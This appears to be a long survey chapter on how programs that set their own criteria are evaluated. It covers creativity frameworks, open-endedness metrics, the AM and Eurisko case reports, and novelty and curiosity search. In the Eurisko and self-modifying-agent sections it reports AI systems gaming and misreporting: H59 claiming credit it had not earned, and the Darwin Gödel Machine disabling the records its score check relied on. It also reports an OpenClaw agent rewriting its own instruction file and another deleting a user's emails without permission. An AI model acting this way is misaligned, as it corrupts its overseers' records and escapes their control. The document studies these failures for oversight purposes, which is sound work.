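Some researchers object to judging output alone. Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, imagines two paintings of apparently random dots. In one, each dot represents a friend of the artist. Its colour shows the artist's feelings about the friend, and its position shows how close they are. In the other, the artist mixed colours at random and dabbed them on. Colton thinks a buyer can reasonably prefer the first painting even if nobody can tell the two apart by looking.

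Colton's alternative is a "creative tripod" of skill, appreciation and imagination. Audiences must perceive all three in a program's behaviour before they will accept the program as creative. AARON, a painting program the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, fails this test because it cannot judge the value of its own pictures. Cohen looked through its output each morning and decided what to keep.

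A program does better on this test when it generates its own criterion. Colton connected an automated painter, The Painting Fool, to the mathematical discovery program HR, which invented new functions for scoring scenes. Colton writes that this greatly increased the perception of imagination in the system. Colton considers fixed measures of good and bad pictures unsuitable because a painting program should eventually develop its own taste, as painters do.

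In a thought experiment, Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, asks whether passing both Ritchie's criteria and the tripod is enough to make a program creative. An imaginary program called RASTER has the task of making recognisable black-and-white images, and it works as follows:

1. Generate an image of 450 × 350 pixels at random.
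2. Pick a random picture from the web and convert it to black and white.
3. Measure the difference between the two.
4. If the difference is below a small threshold, output the random image. Otherwise start again.

As the threshold shrinks towards zero, every image that RASTER outputs becomes recognisable, because it nearly matches a real picture. Ventura gives the program no inspiring set and uses recognisability as the rating for both typicality and quality. Most of the 18 criteria then become redundant, trivial or undefined. RASTER meets the three that remain, since its average quality is high, nearly all its outputs are good, and none copies an inspiring set. It also arguably satisfies the tripod, since random search can pass for imagination, the comparison with web pictures for appreciation, and the finished images for skill.

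A variant, iRASTER, alters and recombines example images and meets six of the seven applicable criteria. Ventura says RASTER is definitely not creative but is less sure about iRASTER.

RASTER passes because its filter tests for the same quality that the evaluation measures, so the evaluation only confirms that the filter worked. Similarly, a program's own scoring function only confirms that the program kept the outputs that scored well.

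Ventura suggests two fixes. One is to require success on a variety of criteria, but this fails on one reading, since RASTER meets every criterion that applies to it. The other is to measure efficiency as the proportion of all candidates that the program keeps. This would rule out RASTER, which relies on blind luck, because the number of possible images of that size has more than 47,000 digits, and almost none of those images look like anything. But the measure would also penalise a system that discards many candidates because its standards are high, and it would give a perfect score to a system that gives every candidate top marks.

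### Credit for inventing a standard

The FACE model of Colton, Charnley and Pease, in *Computational Creativity Theory*, goes further and treats the invention of a standard as a creative act. Its initials stand for the four things that a program might produce:

- Framing information (F): text that explains or adds meaning to the work.
- An aesthetic measure (A): a function that gives the work a score.
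- A concept (C): a procedure that turns inputs into outputs.
- An expression (E): one input together with its output.

In the number program, "is prime" is a concept, the result that 7 is prime is an expression, and rarity is an aesthetic measure. A program can also invent a method for producing any of the four, so there are eight types of act in all.

One way to use the model is to count an act as more creative if it produces strictly more of these types, so ⟨A, C, E⟩ ranks above ⟨C, E⟩. The number program therefore ranks higher if it invents the rarity measure itself, even though its properties stay the same. The ranking depends on who produced the measure, not on how good the measure is.

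The model also includes a qualitative comparison, based on the outputs' average, best and worst scores and the proportion of outputs that score above a threshold. These statistics are informative if a person supplied the aesthetic measure, but if the program supplied it, they have the same weakness as Ritchie's criterion 4.

In *Computational Creativity*, Colton and Wiggins describe using the program HR to write scoring functions for The Painting Fool. Researchers had already written one by hand that scored city scenes by how the buildings' size, shape, colour and position were related. HR generated ten alternatives, and The Painting Fool evolved a high-scoring scene for each. One function favoured having more buildings in the centre, which produced a scene with buildings stacked on top of one another. Colton and Wiggins welcome such surprises as essential to the field, though an engineer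 who had asked for a plausible city would call the same scene a failure.

They also found that the standards a program invents can make its output worse. A program that wrote poems about newspaper articles began with fixed templates. Its developers then had it produce its own templates, invent a measure for choosing among its poems and write a commentary on the result. The researchers thought readers would judge the more sophisticated version's poems to be worse. They call this the "latent heat" effect, because melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. The poems may get better again as the program improves, but until then its FACE ranking rises even though they are getting worse.

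The model's notation is more useful to an overseer than its rankings. A bar over a letter shows that a programmer or user supplied that item, so the notation records who wrote the criterion but not whether the program used it. Colton and colleagues argue that when The Painting Fool made collages from news stories, it generated the aesthetic that a collage should illustrate its story's theme. They add that the program never applied this measure to its collages.

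### Whether a program's reasons can be checked

Framing raises a similar problem, because a program can state reasons that played no part in its choices. In *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity*, Charnley, Pease and Colton say framing can cover the motivation, intention and process behind a work, among other things. How far an overseer can verify these depends on the kind of claim. The examples below are for a program that has chosen the property "is 37".

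| Type of claim | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The property has a rarity of 0.99 | Count the examples again |
| Process | Rarity was the reason for choosing it over "is prime" | Read the log, then remove the rarity score and rerun the choice |
| Context | Mathematicians have not studied it before | Search the literature |
| Motive | It expresses solitude | None, unless the system stores its goals in a readable form |

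The rerun matters because a reason can be true without being the cause. "Is 37" is rare, but the program may have chosen it for another reason, such as its short definition. If the program makes the same choice with the rarity score removed, rarity was not needed. The rerun would also expose the mistaken self-explanation that Jennings describes, in which a system gives rules that roughly fit its verdicts but did not produce them.

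Framing was not meant to serve as an audit record. Colton and Wiggins recommend that software write stories about its work that "may involve elements of fiction", although they also want people to be able to question the software about its motivations and processes. Colton and colleagues list obfuscation among the uses of framing, since hiding part of the process gives the audience more to interpret. They also planned a model of how software could disguise its creative acts. Fiction and disguise may suit an artwork, but they would defeat the purpose of an explanation from a system that designs drugs.

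It is unclear how much framing affects people's judgments. Colton had anecdotal evidence that people valued The Painting Fool's pictures more when they could watch it add each stroke. Lamb and colleagues cite an experiment by McGregor and others in which framing had no significant effect on ratings of computer-generated work. Ventura raises a broader worry about the tripod. If the test is whether people perceive skill, appreciation and imagination, then a program that promotes itself well might pass without having them.

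### SPECS and the evaluation of evaluation methods

Anna Jordanous's Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems (SPECS) requires evaluators to state what creativity means, both in general and in the system's field, before they test the system. They then turn that definition into testable standards, test the system against them, and report the results.

Jordanous recommends defining creativity by 14 components, drawn from a study of how people use the word. The components include originality, value, domain competence, independence, social interaction, and thinking and evaluation. In a case study, people with musical knowledge learned about several programs that improvise music, listened to examples and rated each program on all 14. Jordanous's evaluation procedure, SPECS, does not combine the ratings into one score, so a program can score well on independence and badly on value.

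This makes SPECS better suited to systems that set their own criteria. Evaluators may credit a system with independence for inventing its own measure, but they still judge its output by theirs. This protection depends on who does the testing. SPECS encourages independent judges but does not require them, and it also allows quantitative tests, so a careless evaluator could still use the system's own score as the test for value.

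To compare such methods, Jordanous (2014), in *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, proposes five standards:

- Correctness: the findings accurately and fully reflect the system's creativity.
- Usefulness: they help people understand and improve the system.
- Faithfulness: the method captures creativity rather than some other quality.
- Usability: people can apply the method without great difficulty.
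- Generality: it works for many types of system.

Three developers of music improvisation programs used these standards to assess five evaluation methods: SPECS (using the 14 components), Ritchie's criteria, the tripod, FACE and a simple opinion survey. They saw the results under anonymous labels and in random order, and judged correctness and usefulness before learning how each method worked.

Only two of them ranked all five methods. Al Biles put SPECS first and the tripod second, while Bob Keller put Ritchie's criteria first, SPECS second and the tripod last. Two conflicting rankings are not enough to show which method is best. Jordanous had also devised SPECS, so the anonymous labels were a sensible precaution. FACE has a further problem, because Jordanous's earlier work, according to Lamb and colleagues, found that it ranked improvisation programs in the opposite order to the other methods.

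None of the five standards directly covers whether a system could influence its own result. Omitting this was reasonable for programs that played jazz and had no stake in the evaluation, but it would be a natural sixth standard for a system that trains on its scores.

### Human judges and their critics

Pease, Winterstein and Colton proposed an early set of measures in 2001. As Lamb and colleagues summarise it, a work's value can be people's emotional response to it or how well it achieves its creator's goal. The emotional response is an outside check. If a program picks its own goals, the second measure is self-evaluation, and the program can score well by picking an easy goal.

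When outside raters judge a system's output, someone still has to choose how to combine their ratings. According to Ritchie, the same researchers offered five ways to do this, including the average of all ratings and the average of the positive ones. If two people give a poem +5 and eight give it −5, the first average is −3 and the second is +5. A system that could choose the formula could therefore raise its score without changing the poem or the ratings.

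Lamb and colleagues consider self-evaluation appropriate while a program is working, because the program needs some way to improve its drafts. But they advise against judging a system only by its own assessment.

Colton and Wiggins drop the requirement of value from their definition of computational creativity, which refers to behaviour that "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". They leave it out because a program may invent and justify its own measures of value, and they propose studying the impact of the program's work instead.

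The IDEA model, which Colton and colleagues published alongside FACE, quantifies impact. Each member of an idealised audience gives a liking score from −1 to +1 and an effort score from 0 to 1, for how long they are willing to spend trying to understand the work. A work that half the audience loves (+1) and half hates (−1) has a popularity of 0.5, a divisiveness of 1 and an indifference of 0. A work that nobody cares about either way (0) also has a popularity of 0.5, but its divisiveness is 0 and its indifference is 1. Both works would have the same average rating.

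An advantage of measuring impact is that the system does not write the audience's reactions. However, impact is a weak indicator of whether those reactions are welcome. A work that everyone instantly detests gets the highest possible score for "shock", which is a form of impact in the model. A system that trained on audience reactions would also turn them into a proxy. Colton and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not yet cover works that change people's opinions, for example by introducing them to a new aesthetic.

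In *Generative Music Evaluation*, Loughran and O'Neill argue for relying less on human audiences because human judgement suffers from bias, fatigue and preconceptions. In one listening test they cite, music technology students reported hearing synthesised sounds although every note was a recording of a real instrument. More fundamentally, they argue that seeking human approval may hold machines back, because people might not recognise work that surpasses their own.

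The researchers therefore favour autonomous statistical evaluation. One example is a "preference function", which chooses between items logically and reproducibly. Its choices must be consistent with each other but need not match people's. Another example, which they were still developing at the time, uses a population of artificial critics to rate melodies. Each critic's fitness depends on how closely its ratings correlate with those of the whole population, and the researchers judge the system by how the diversity of its melodies changes.

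These measures can detect erratic judgement, but consistency is easy to achieve. The rarity rule is always consistent, yet it always ranks "is 37" above "is prime". A population of critics can likewise agree perfectly on a pointless preference. Tracking diversity is useful for showing whether the melodies are becoming more alike, but random noises can also be diverse.

Loughran and O'Neill accept that critics may say systems that set their own criteria do not make good music by human standards, and they ask whether that matters. This may not matter in music, because people can stop listening. It matters more when people will have to take a drug or rely on code that such a system produces. Loughran and O'Neill expect human tests to remain common and do not propose abolishing them, but they do not want them to be the only tests.

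Lamb and colleagues report that one small study found a bias against computer-generated music, but several later studies found little overall bias against computers. They also argue that anyone who wants to judge machines by non-human standards must say what those standards are, because otherwise nobody can show that a system has improved.

The two sides differ most over work that people cannot understand. The IDEA model has a "disorientation" stage, where everything a program does is so unfamiliar that its audience has no context for judging it. Colton and colleagues expect such a program to have little impact. Loughran and O'Neill think the audience may be at fault when it fails to appreciate a machine's work. An overseer who cannot judge the work has a reason not to rely on it, even if it is excellent.

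### Counting novelty in open-ended search

Researchers in open-ended search try to avoid questions of taste by counting what a system produces. Evolutionary activity statistics, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced in the early 1990s, treat survival as a sign of usefulness. Each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype, has a counter that goes up at every time step the component is present. A component becomes significant when its counter passes a threshold. Researchers set the threshold with a "neutral shadow", a parallel run with the same pattern of births and deaths but random selection. If new significant components keep appearing and total activity keeps growing, the system counts as having unbounded evolutionary activity.

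The shadow run helps separate selection from luck, but it cannot show whether the system selects for anything worthwhile. Suppose the number program keeps extending its range, adds "is 101", "is 102" and so on, and deletes properties shared by more numbers because its criteria now favor rarity. The one-number properties outlast their counterparts in the shadow run, so the statistics count an endless series of successes.

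*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) splits open-endedness into four measurements. It first removes lineages that die out within a set period, so that short-lived mutants do not inflate the results. Each measurement still has a trivial solution:

| Measurement | What it counts | A trivial way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Surviving types that were absent at the previous check | Alternate between two sets of types |
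| Novelty | Surviving types that have never appeared before | Add a serial number to each type |
| Complexity | Parts of the most complex surviving type that affect its fitness | Reward length, so that every part affects fitness |
| Ecology | The variety of surviving types, which is highest when many are equally common | Keep equal numbers of many near-identical types |

The complexity measurement is the most vulnerable when a system sets its own criteria. It counts a part only if that part contributes to fitness, which normally excludes padding, but a system that writes its own fitness function can define fitness so that padding counts.

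A third measure comes from work on POET, a system that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far and if the system later solves it. The original POET's count at first rose about as fast as the enhanced version's, but later slowed.

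ANNECS is harder to inflate than a plain count of new courses, because it rises only when agents learn something. But what they learn may be worthless. If a system could write any task and its success test, it could set one password after another and give partial credit for each correct character. Every password would be hard at first and solvable later, so the count would rise for as long as the system ran.

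ANNECS is still used, in modified form. OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, uses language models to write both the tasks and the code that checks for success. The paper reports a version of ANNECS that also requires a language model to rate each new task as interesting. This condition would exclude the passwords if the model judged well, but it is not an outside check, because a model of interestingness also guides the system's own choice of tasks.

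The older creativity frameworks have not lasted as well. Lamb and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Ritchie's model had fallen out of favour and that researchers often devised their own criteria for their projects. More recent systems that set their own objectives also tend to have task-specific tests, such as the hidden metrics and bacterial tests for SAGA's antibiotic candidates. These tests reveal little about creativity in general, but they can show whether the output does what people need.

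Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of creativity, partly because they have different goals. Lamb and colleagues distinguish between making art, engineering a useful tool and testing a theory of human thought, each of which calls for a different kind of evaluation. They also cite evidence that creative skill in one field does not carry over well to others, which casts doubt on any universal scale.

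To measure open-endedness, someone has to decide what counts as a different output. Suppose a program looks for properties of the integers from 1 to 100. If properties are counted by their wording, "is even" and "is divisible by 2" are two discoveries, and the program can appear open-ended by rephrasing them forever. If properties are counted by which of the integers have them, these two are one discovery, and the total can never exceed 2¹⁰⁰. A system that can choose how to classify its own outputs can pick the classification that favours it, so an overseer who relies on such a count needs to fix the classification before the run begins.

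## Case reports from AM and Eurisko to self-modifying agents

Programs that rate their own discoveries predate most formal methods for judging them. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, completed AM, which invented mathematical concepts and ranked them by its own measure of how interesting they were. His next program, Eurisko, could also change the rules it used for ranking. Some of the problems Lenat had with these programs have since recurred in AI agents.

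### How AM ranked its tasks

AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality (Lenat, 1976). It also had 250 heuristics for suggesting tasks, defining concepts and spotting patterns. It had no final goal and could not prove anything.

Each concept had a number from 0 to 1,000 called its Worth. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as "check the examples of primes", and normally worked on the one with the highest priority. A task combined an action (check), a facet of a concept (its examples) and the concept itself (primes). It also came with one or more reasons, whose ratings are *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on in this formula:

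priority = √(*R*₁² + *R*₂² + …)/1000 × (0.2 × worth of action + 0.3 × worth of facet + 0.5 × Worth of concept)

The first factor could not exceed 1. In Lenat's example, the action is worth 100, the facet 700 and the concept 800, so the bracketed term is 630. Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a first factor of 0.648. Multiplying the two gives a priority of 408.

Lenat wrote this formula, the fixed values for actions and facets, and the small formulas inside the heuristics that rated each reason. AM did not revise these scoring rules and could not write new ones, but it did revise its scores for particular concepts. It assigned a Worth to every concept it invented, raised that number when something interesting turned up, and otherwise let it slowly decline.

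One of AM's heuristics applied when a test almost always failed. AM compared 244 random pairs of lists and found that the lists were equal in only two. Because the ratio of successes to failures was below 0.05, the heuristic suggested looking for a looser version of equality, and rated this reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 363. By loosening equality, AM arrived at "has the same length as", a forerunner of the natural numbers. It went on to multiplication, divisors and primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation.

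AM also explored a topic that its author, Lenat, would have dropped: numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat thought the opposite extreme, the primes, was far more valuable, and he disliked the time AM spent on this topic. But the search turned up a regularity in how these numbers factorise. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had found the same regularity in 1915, though Lenat didn't know this at the time. If AM had needed Lenat's approval for each topic, it might never have found it.

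Such successes were rare. Lenat estimated that AM's best run produced about 25 important concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 "losers". He counted two moments of insight and about 20 times as many of "stupid misdirection". In one misdirection, AM rated composition (applying one operation after another) as interesting and looked for examples of it. It composed composition with itself, then did the same with the result, producing an almost useless operation that takes five operations as inputs. Lenat stopped most of these loops by adding a heuristic that treated very regular behaviour as a warning sign.

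Lenat also altered AM and reran it, which makes this case better documented than most later ones.

| Change to AM | Result |
|---|---|
| Every starting concept begins with a Worth of 200 | The same main discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long |
| Every concept, old or new, keeps a Worth of 200 | Delays grew as the run went on, to about a factor of five |
| AM picks at random from the top 20 tasks | Major discoveries took about three times as long, and AM kept dropping topics midway |
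| Priority depends only on the number of reasons | Tasks with several poor reasons displaced tasks with one or two good ones |
| Lenat removes the concept of equality | AM never discovered numbers |

In the first test, the Worth numbers were back near their usual values by the end of the run, so AM's revisions to its own scores mainly affected how fast it worked. The reasons mattered more than the scores, and they came from heuristics that Lenat had written.

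### Why AM stalled and what critics disputed

AM's progress slowed as its concepts moved away from set theory. It had few heuristics about numbers, so it had to use very general ones about objects, and it could not invent good replacements. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, call this inability AM's ultimate limitation.

Lenat gives a further explanation in *EURISKO* (1983). AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and invented concepts by editing these programs. For example, it could take the definition of a set whose members are all sets, replace "set" with "list", and get a list whose members are all lists. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small edits often produced meaningful concepts. As definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the edits succeeded less often. Lenat concluded that AM's success looked "much more like a fluke",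 because its early discoveries had depended partly on Lisp and not just on its criteria for what was interesting.

Ritchie, who later devised the 18 criteria for creative programs, and Hanna argued in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that the published descriptions of AM did not match what the program did. Lenat's thesis partly supports this. It presents the heuristics as separate rules in English, but Lenat acknowledges that the code often combined them into large pieces of program, which made it hard to trace what each one contributed. The reported number of heuristics also differs, from 250 in the thesis to 243 in the paper on Eurisko. Someone who had approved the English rules would therefore not have known exactly what the program was running.

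Another problem was that Lenat both wrote the heuristics and judged which discoveries were good. The thesis concedes that an author who already knows a result may unconsciously build a path to it into the heuristics. Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM caused surprise and controversy because it seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed.

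### Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit

Eurisko treated heuristics as concepts, so it could score, edit and invent them too. Some heuristics judged the value of discoveries and others judged heuristics, so Eurisko could revise its criteria for both.

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's team excitedly examined it but could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever some heuristic made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

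A simplified example shows why this worked. Suppose a rule's Worth is the average Worth of the conjectures credited to it. Rules A and B each make two conjectures. Rule C makes none, but adds its name to the best conjecture from A and the best from B.

| Rule | Worth of the conjectures credited to it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 and 300 | 600 |
| B | 800 and 200 | 500 |
| C | 900 and 800 | 850 |

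Removing rule C and rerunning the program would show that C contributed nothing to the four conjectures, because all four would still appear. Checking the conjectures themselves would not reveal this, since every one has the right score.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could have altered any safeguard. The team finally put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify.

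They caught H59 because its score was so high that they wanted to understand it. They might have missed a heuristic that took credit for a few ordinary conjectures.

Another heuristic was that all heuristics created by the program were terrible and should be eliminated. Eurisko happened to eliminate that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem. If it had eliminated them in a different order, it could have lost much of what it had learned.

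In a third case, Eurisko caught its own mistake. It had loosened a successful heuristic by changing "and" to "or" in the quick test for whether the heuristic might apply. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was relevant no more often. Eurisko recorded both frequencies, so it could detect the mistake and delete the new version. It also wrote several rules that would have prevented the change, tried them out and kept two, one of them in a modified form. Eurisko could correct this error because its records showed whether the heuristic was useful, whereas H59 had corrupted the records that determined its score.

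Eurisko often ran overnight, and in the morning Lenat removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones that he "understood and liked". This human review regularly corrected the program's criteria from outside, but it favoured ideas Lenat could follow.

Eurisko's best-known success was winning the national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. Players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules, and Eurisko tested its designs in simulated battles. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, adding that neither could have won alone.

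Many of Eurisko's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and crewed them with 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Another design, a tiny, fast ship that no normal enemy could hit, came from a simulation in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat.

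Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the score was for. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the fleets won it. If a navy had used the game to choose real ships, the same designs would have failed. Lenat acknowledged that they exploited unrealistic rules and that naval designers could learn little from them. The tournament's organisers then changed the rules to close the loopholes, but Eurisko found new ones.

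### Programs with their own taste

A designer who wants an art program to judge its own work can give it a formula. One such formula, by the mathematician George Birkhoff, rates the square as the most beautiful polygon, according to a note in Cohen, Nake and colleagues' *Evaluation of Creative Aesthetics* (2012). Johnson (2021) objects in *Aesthetics, Artificial Intelligence, and Search-based Art* that any fixed measure limits creativity and invites later artists to make work that the measure cannot handle.

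A program can also learn its criteria from human judgments. In *An Artistic Dialogue with the Artificial*, Norton, Heath and Ventura (2011) describe DARCI, which alters photographs to match adjectives such as "happy" or "bright". People labelled hundreds of images with adjectives through a public website, and neural networks learned to associate the labels with features of the images. DARCI then tried combinations of image filters, kept those whose results the networks scored highest, and varied them over many rounds.

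The networks considered only light, colour, texture and shape. A picture could therefore score as "happy" because of its colours, whatever it showed.

One exercise tested DARCI's training images. The researchers invented three words, "orfly", "bromerly" and "flamping", to stand for weird, blocky and lonely. They gave each group of artists one of the words, along with DARCI's training images for the adjective it replaced, and asked the group to make pictures that expressed the word. Students who knew nothing about the exercise then sorted the pictures into three sets and misplaced only one picture.

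People could evidently recognise something in the labelled images. But the exercise did not test whether DARCI's networks had learned the same thing. To test that, the students would have had to sort DARCI's own pictures. The project ended with an art show in which DARCI was the only juror.

Failures are harder to identify in art because the people involved may welcome them. One participant worried that DARCI would learn a degraded version of what its teachers meant, and had the group photocopy drawings and then recopy the copies 50 times. The drawings became unrecognisable, but the group concluded that imperfect learning was good because it left room for novelty. Colton and Wiggins took a similar view of the stacked buildings that The Painting Fool produced under an invented scoring function. Researchers who see such results as discoveries have little reason to record them as errors.

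Johnson points out that ordinary search assumes a work's value stays the same, although real audiences change their minds. Some systems address this by using artificial critics whose standards develop alongside the art. But scores may then rise only because the critics have begun to give higher scores to the same work, so someone also has to test the new critics on old works.

### From digital evolution to self-modifying agents

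A search can also exploit a score that it cannot change. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such anecdotes from researchers. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground, hoping that they would walk or crawl. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. In another, a program-repair tool had to fix faulty sorting software. The tests checked only that the output was in order, and the tool's solution passed them by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

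Anyone who looked at these results could see the problem, but detection is harder if a system can also change the records of what it did. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, selects one to modify, and tests the result on programming problems. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. People had chosen the test, and the language model inside the agent stayed the same.

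The researchers also used the system to work on a known fault, in which agents falsely claimed to have used a tool, for example to run tests. One version earned a perfect score without fixing the fault, by disabling the records that the check relied on. The researchers found this by examining the changes to its code. Like H59, the agent had tampered with the information behind its score. Protecting the scoring code, as Lenat did, is not enough if the system can alter the data that the code reads.

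Sheth and colleagues cite a 2026 case, reported by CrewClaw, in which an agent built with the software OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job on its own initiative. The job added new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that guided the agent's behaviour. The change in behaviour was noticed only two weeks later.

The case is second-hand, and Sheth and colleagues do not describe the added instructions or any harm they caused. Unlike with H59, no suspiciously high score drew attention to the change. Comparing the file each day with an approved copy would have revealed the change after the first night. Some users might not want that restriction, since add-ons for OpenClaw now let agents change their own settings, prompts and memory without asking.

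Sheth and colleagues describe another incident, in which an OpenClaw agent was working on a user's email under an instruction to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Comparing files would not have caught the problem, because nobody had edited the rules. To detect it, an overseer would have to check which instructions the agent was using at each step.

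### Missing counts and causes

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do, because milder ones may never be noticed. H59 was noticed because its score was extreme, and the instruction file was discovered after two weeks of changed behaviour.

The causes of AM's results are also uncertain. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its interesting and novel behaviour, but a methodological failure because nobody did follow-up studies to learn why it succeeded and failed. Lenat's own experiments partly addressed this, but they did not systematically remove heuristics one at a time. Each such test would have taken an hour or two of computing, and Lenat expected to learn little from most of them.

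Some details of Eurisko's story have also changed in retelling. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, in an article on the Alignment Forum, write that one of Eurisko's heuristics named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, but in Lenat's paper it took credit for conjectures. They also write that after Eurisko's second win the organisers threatened to cancel the tournament if Lenat entered again, and that he agreed not to. But in a paper revised three months after that win, Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 tournament.

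To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to count all the changes that a system makes to itself, including the harmless ones. Lenat came close to this for Eurisko's work in mathematics. In about 500 hours, the program considered 1,000 new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later confirmed those ratings. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. Lenat does not report how many heuristics Eurisko created and rejected, or how many took credit as H59 did, although the program recorded each one's creator and creation time.

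## Experiments on search driven by novelty or interestingness

Controlled experiments can identify causes that case reports leave uncertain. The experiments described here replace a goal with an internal measure. An ordinary search for a robot that can cross a maze scores each robot by how close it gets to the exit. An internal measure might instead score the robot by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour, how badly it predicts what it will see next, or how interesting a language model rates its task.

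People wrote most of these measures, but the scores depend on what the system has already done, so the same behaviour can score highly early in a run and poorly later. An internal measure can reward noise, which stays surprising, or endless trivial variations on something the system can already do. It can also fail to detect anything that its description of behaviour leaves out.

### Novelty search

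Some problems are deceptive, meaning that steps towards the goal lead into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed ignoring the goal and rewarding only new behaviour. Their method, novelty search, keeps an archive of behaviours that were very unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the archive and the current population:

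novelty(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)] / *k*

The researcher decides how to describe a behaviour and how to measure the distance between behaviours. The maze experiments described a robot's behaviour only by where it ended up.

Suppose that earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0), that *k* is 2, and that the exit is at (1, 1), behind a wall. Two new robots then finish their runs:

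| Robot | Ends at | Distance from exit | Distances from two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| B | (4, 3) | 3.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

A goal-directed search ranks robot A higher, though it is stuck behind the wall, whereas novelty search ranks robot B higher. Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, which gives the same ranking here. Once B is in the archive, another robot that ends at (4, 3) scores only 1.5, because its nearest neighbours are now 0 and 3 away.

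Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer the robot and compared three ways of selecting them. All other settings were the same.

| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Chance | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for goal-directed search. In the hard maze, searching by closeness to the exit worked no better than chance.

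This is good evidence because reaching the exit is a check independent of novelty search's own criterion. However, the researchers described behaviour by final position because they knew the task was to reach a place, so the description gave the search some information about the goal.

### When novelty search wanders

The mazes also had outer walls, which limited the number of new places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze, robots could wander into the empty space outside and end somewhere new every time without learning to navigate. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly different from the 2 of 100 for goal-directed search. The novelty criterion had worked partly because the walls made trivial novelty hard to find.

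Lehman and Stanley also varied how they described the robot's behaviour in the walled maze. Recording 200 points along the robot's path, instead of only the last one, did not significantly slow the search. Recording only which square of a 4 × 4 grid the robot ended in made the search about three times slower. Novelty search did worst when behaviour was described by the robot's distance from the exit, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That description treats all places at the same distance as identical, so a robot on the right path may not count as novel if another robot has already reached a dead end at the same distance.

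The program that invents properties of the integers from 1 to 100 has a similar difficulty. If it describes a property by the share of numbers that have it, "is prime" has zero distance from "is divisible by 4", because each holds for 25 numbers, and the search may discard primes as nothing new. If it describes a property by the full list of numbers that have it, the two differ on 50 numbers. But a random collection of numbers also differs from most earlier properties on about 50, so the program can keep generating arbitrary lists that count as novel.

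For an overseer, the description of behaviour is as much a part of the criterion as the scoring formula. If behaviour is described only by final position, a real robot that reached a new place by knocking over furniture would get the same score as one that went round it.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

A curious agent, in the technical sense, receives a reward for being wrong. It predicts the result of each action, and its reward is the size of its error. In a common version,

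reward = ‖*f*(*xₜ*, *aₜ*) − φ(*xₜ*₊₁)‖²

where *xₜ* is what the agent observes at time *t*, *aₜ* is its action, φ turns an observation into a list of features, and *f* predicts the features of the next observation. As the agent learns to predict a place, the reward for visiting it falls and the agent moves on.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game's score during training. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well at some games just by staying alive.

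The researchers then used the score as an outside check. Curiosity beat random play in 75% of the Atari games when the agent learned its features by working out which action had led from one observation to the next, and in 70% when the features came from a fixed random network. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the familiar full wall, so a curious agent tries to survive.

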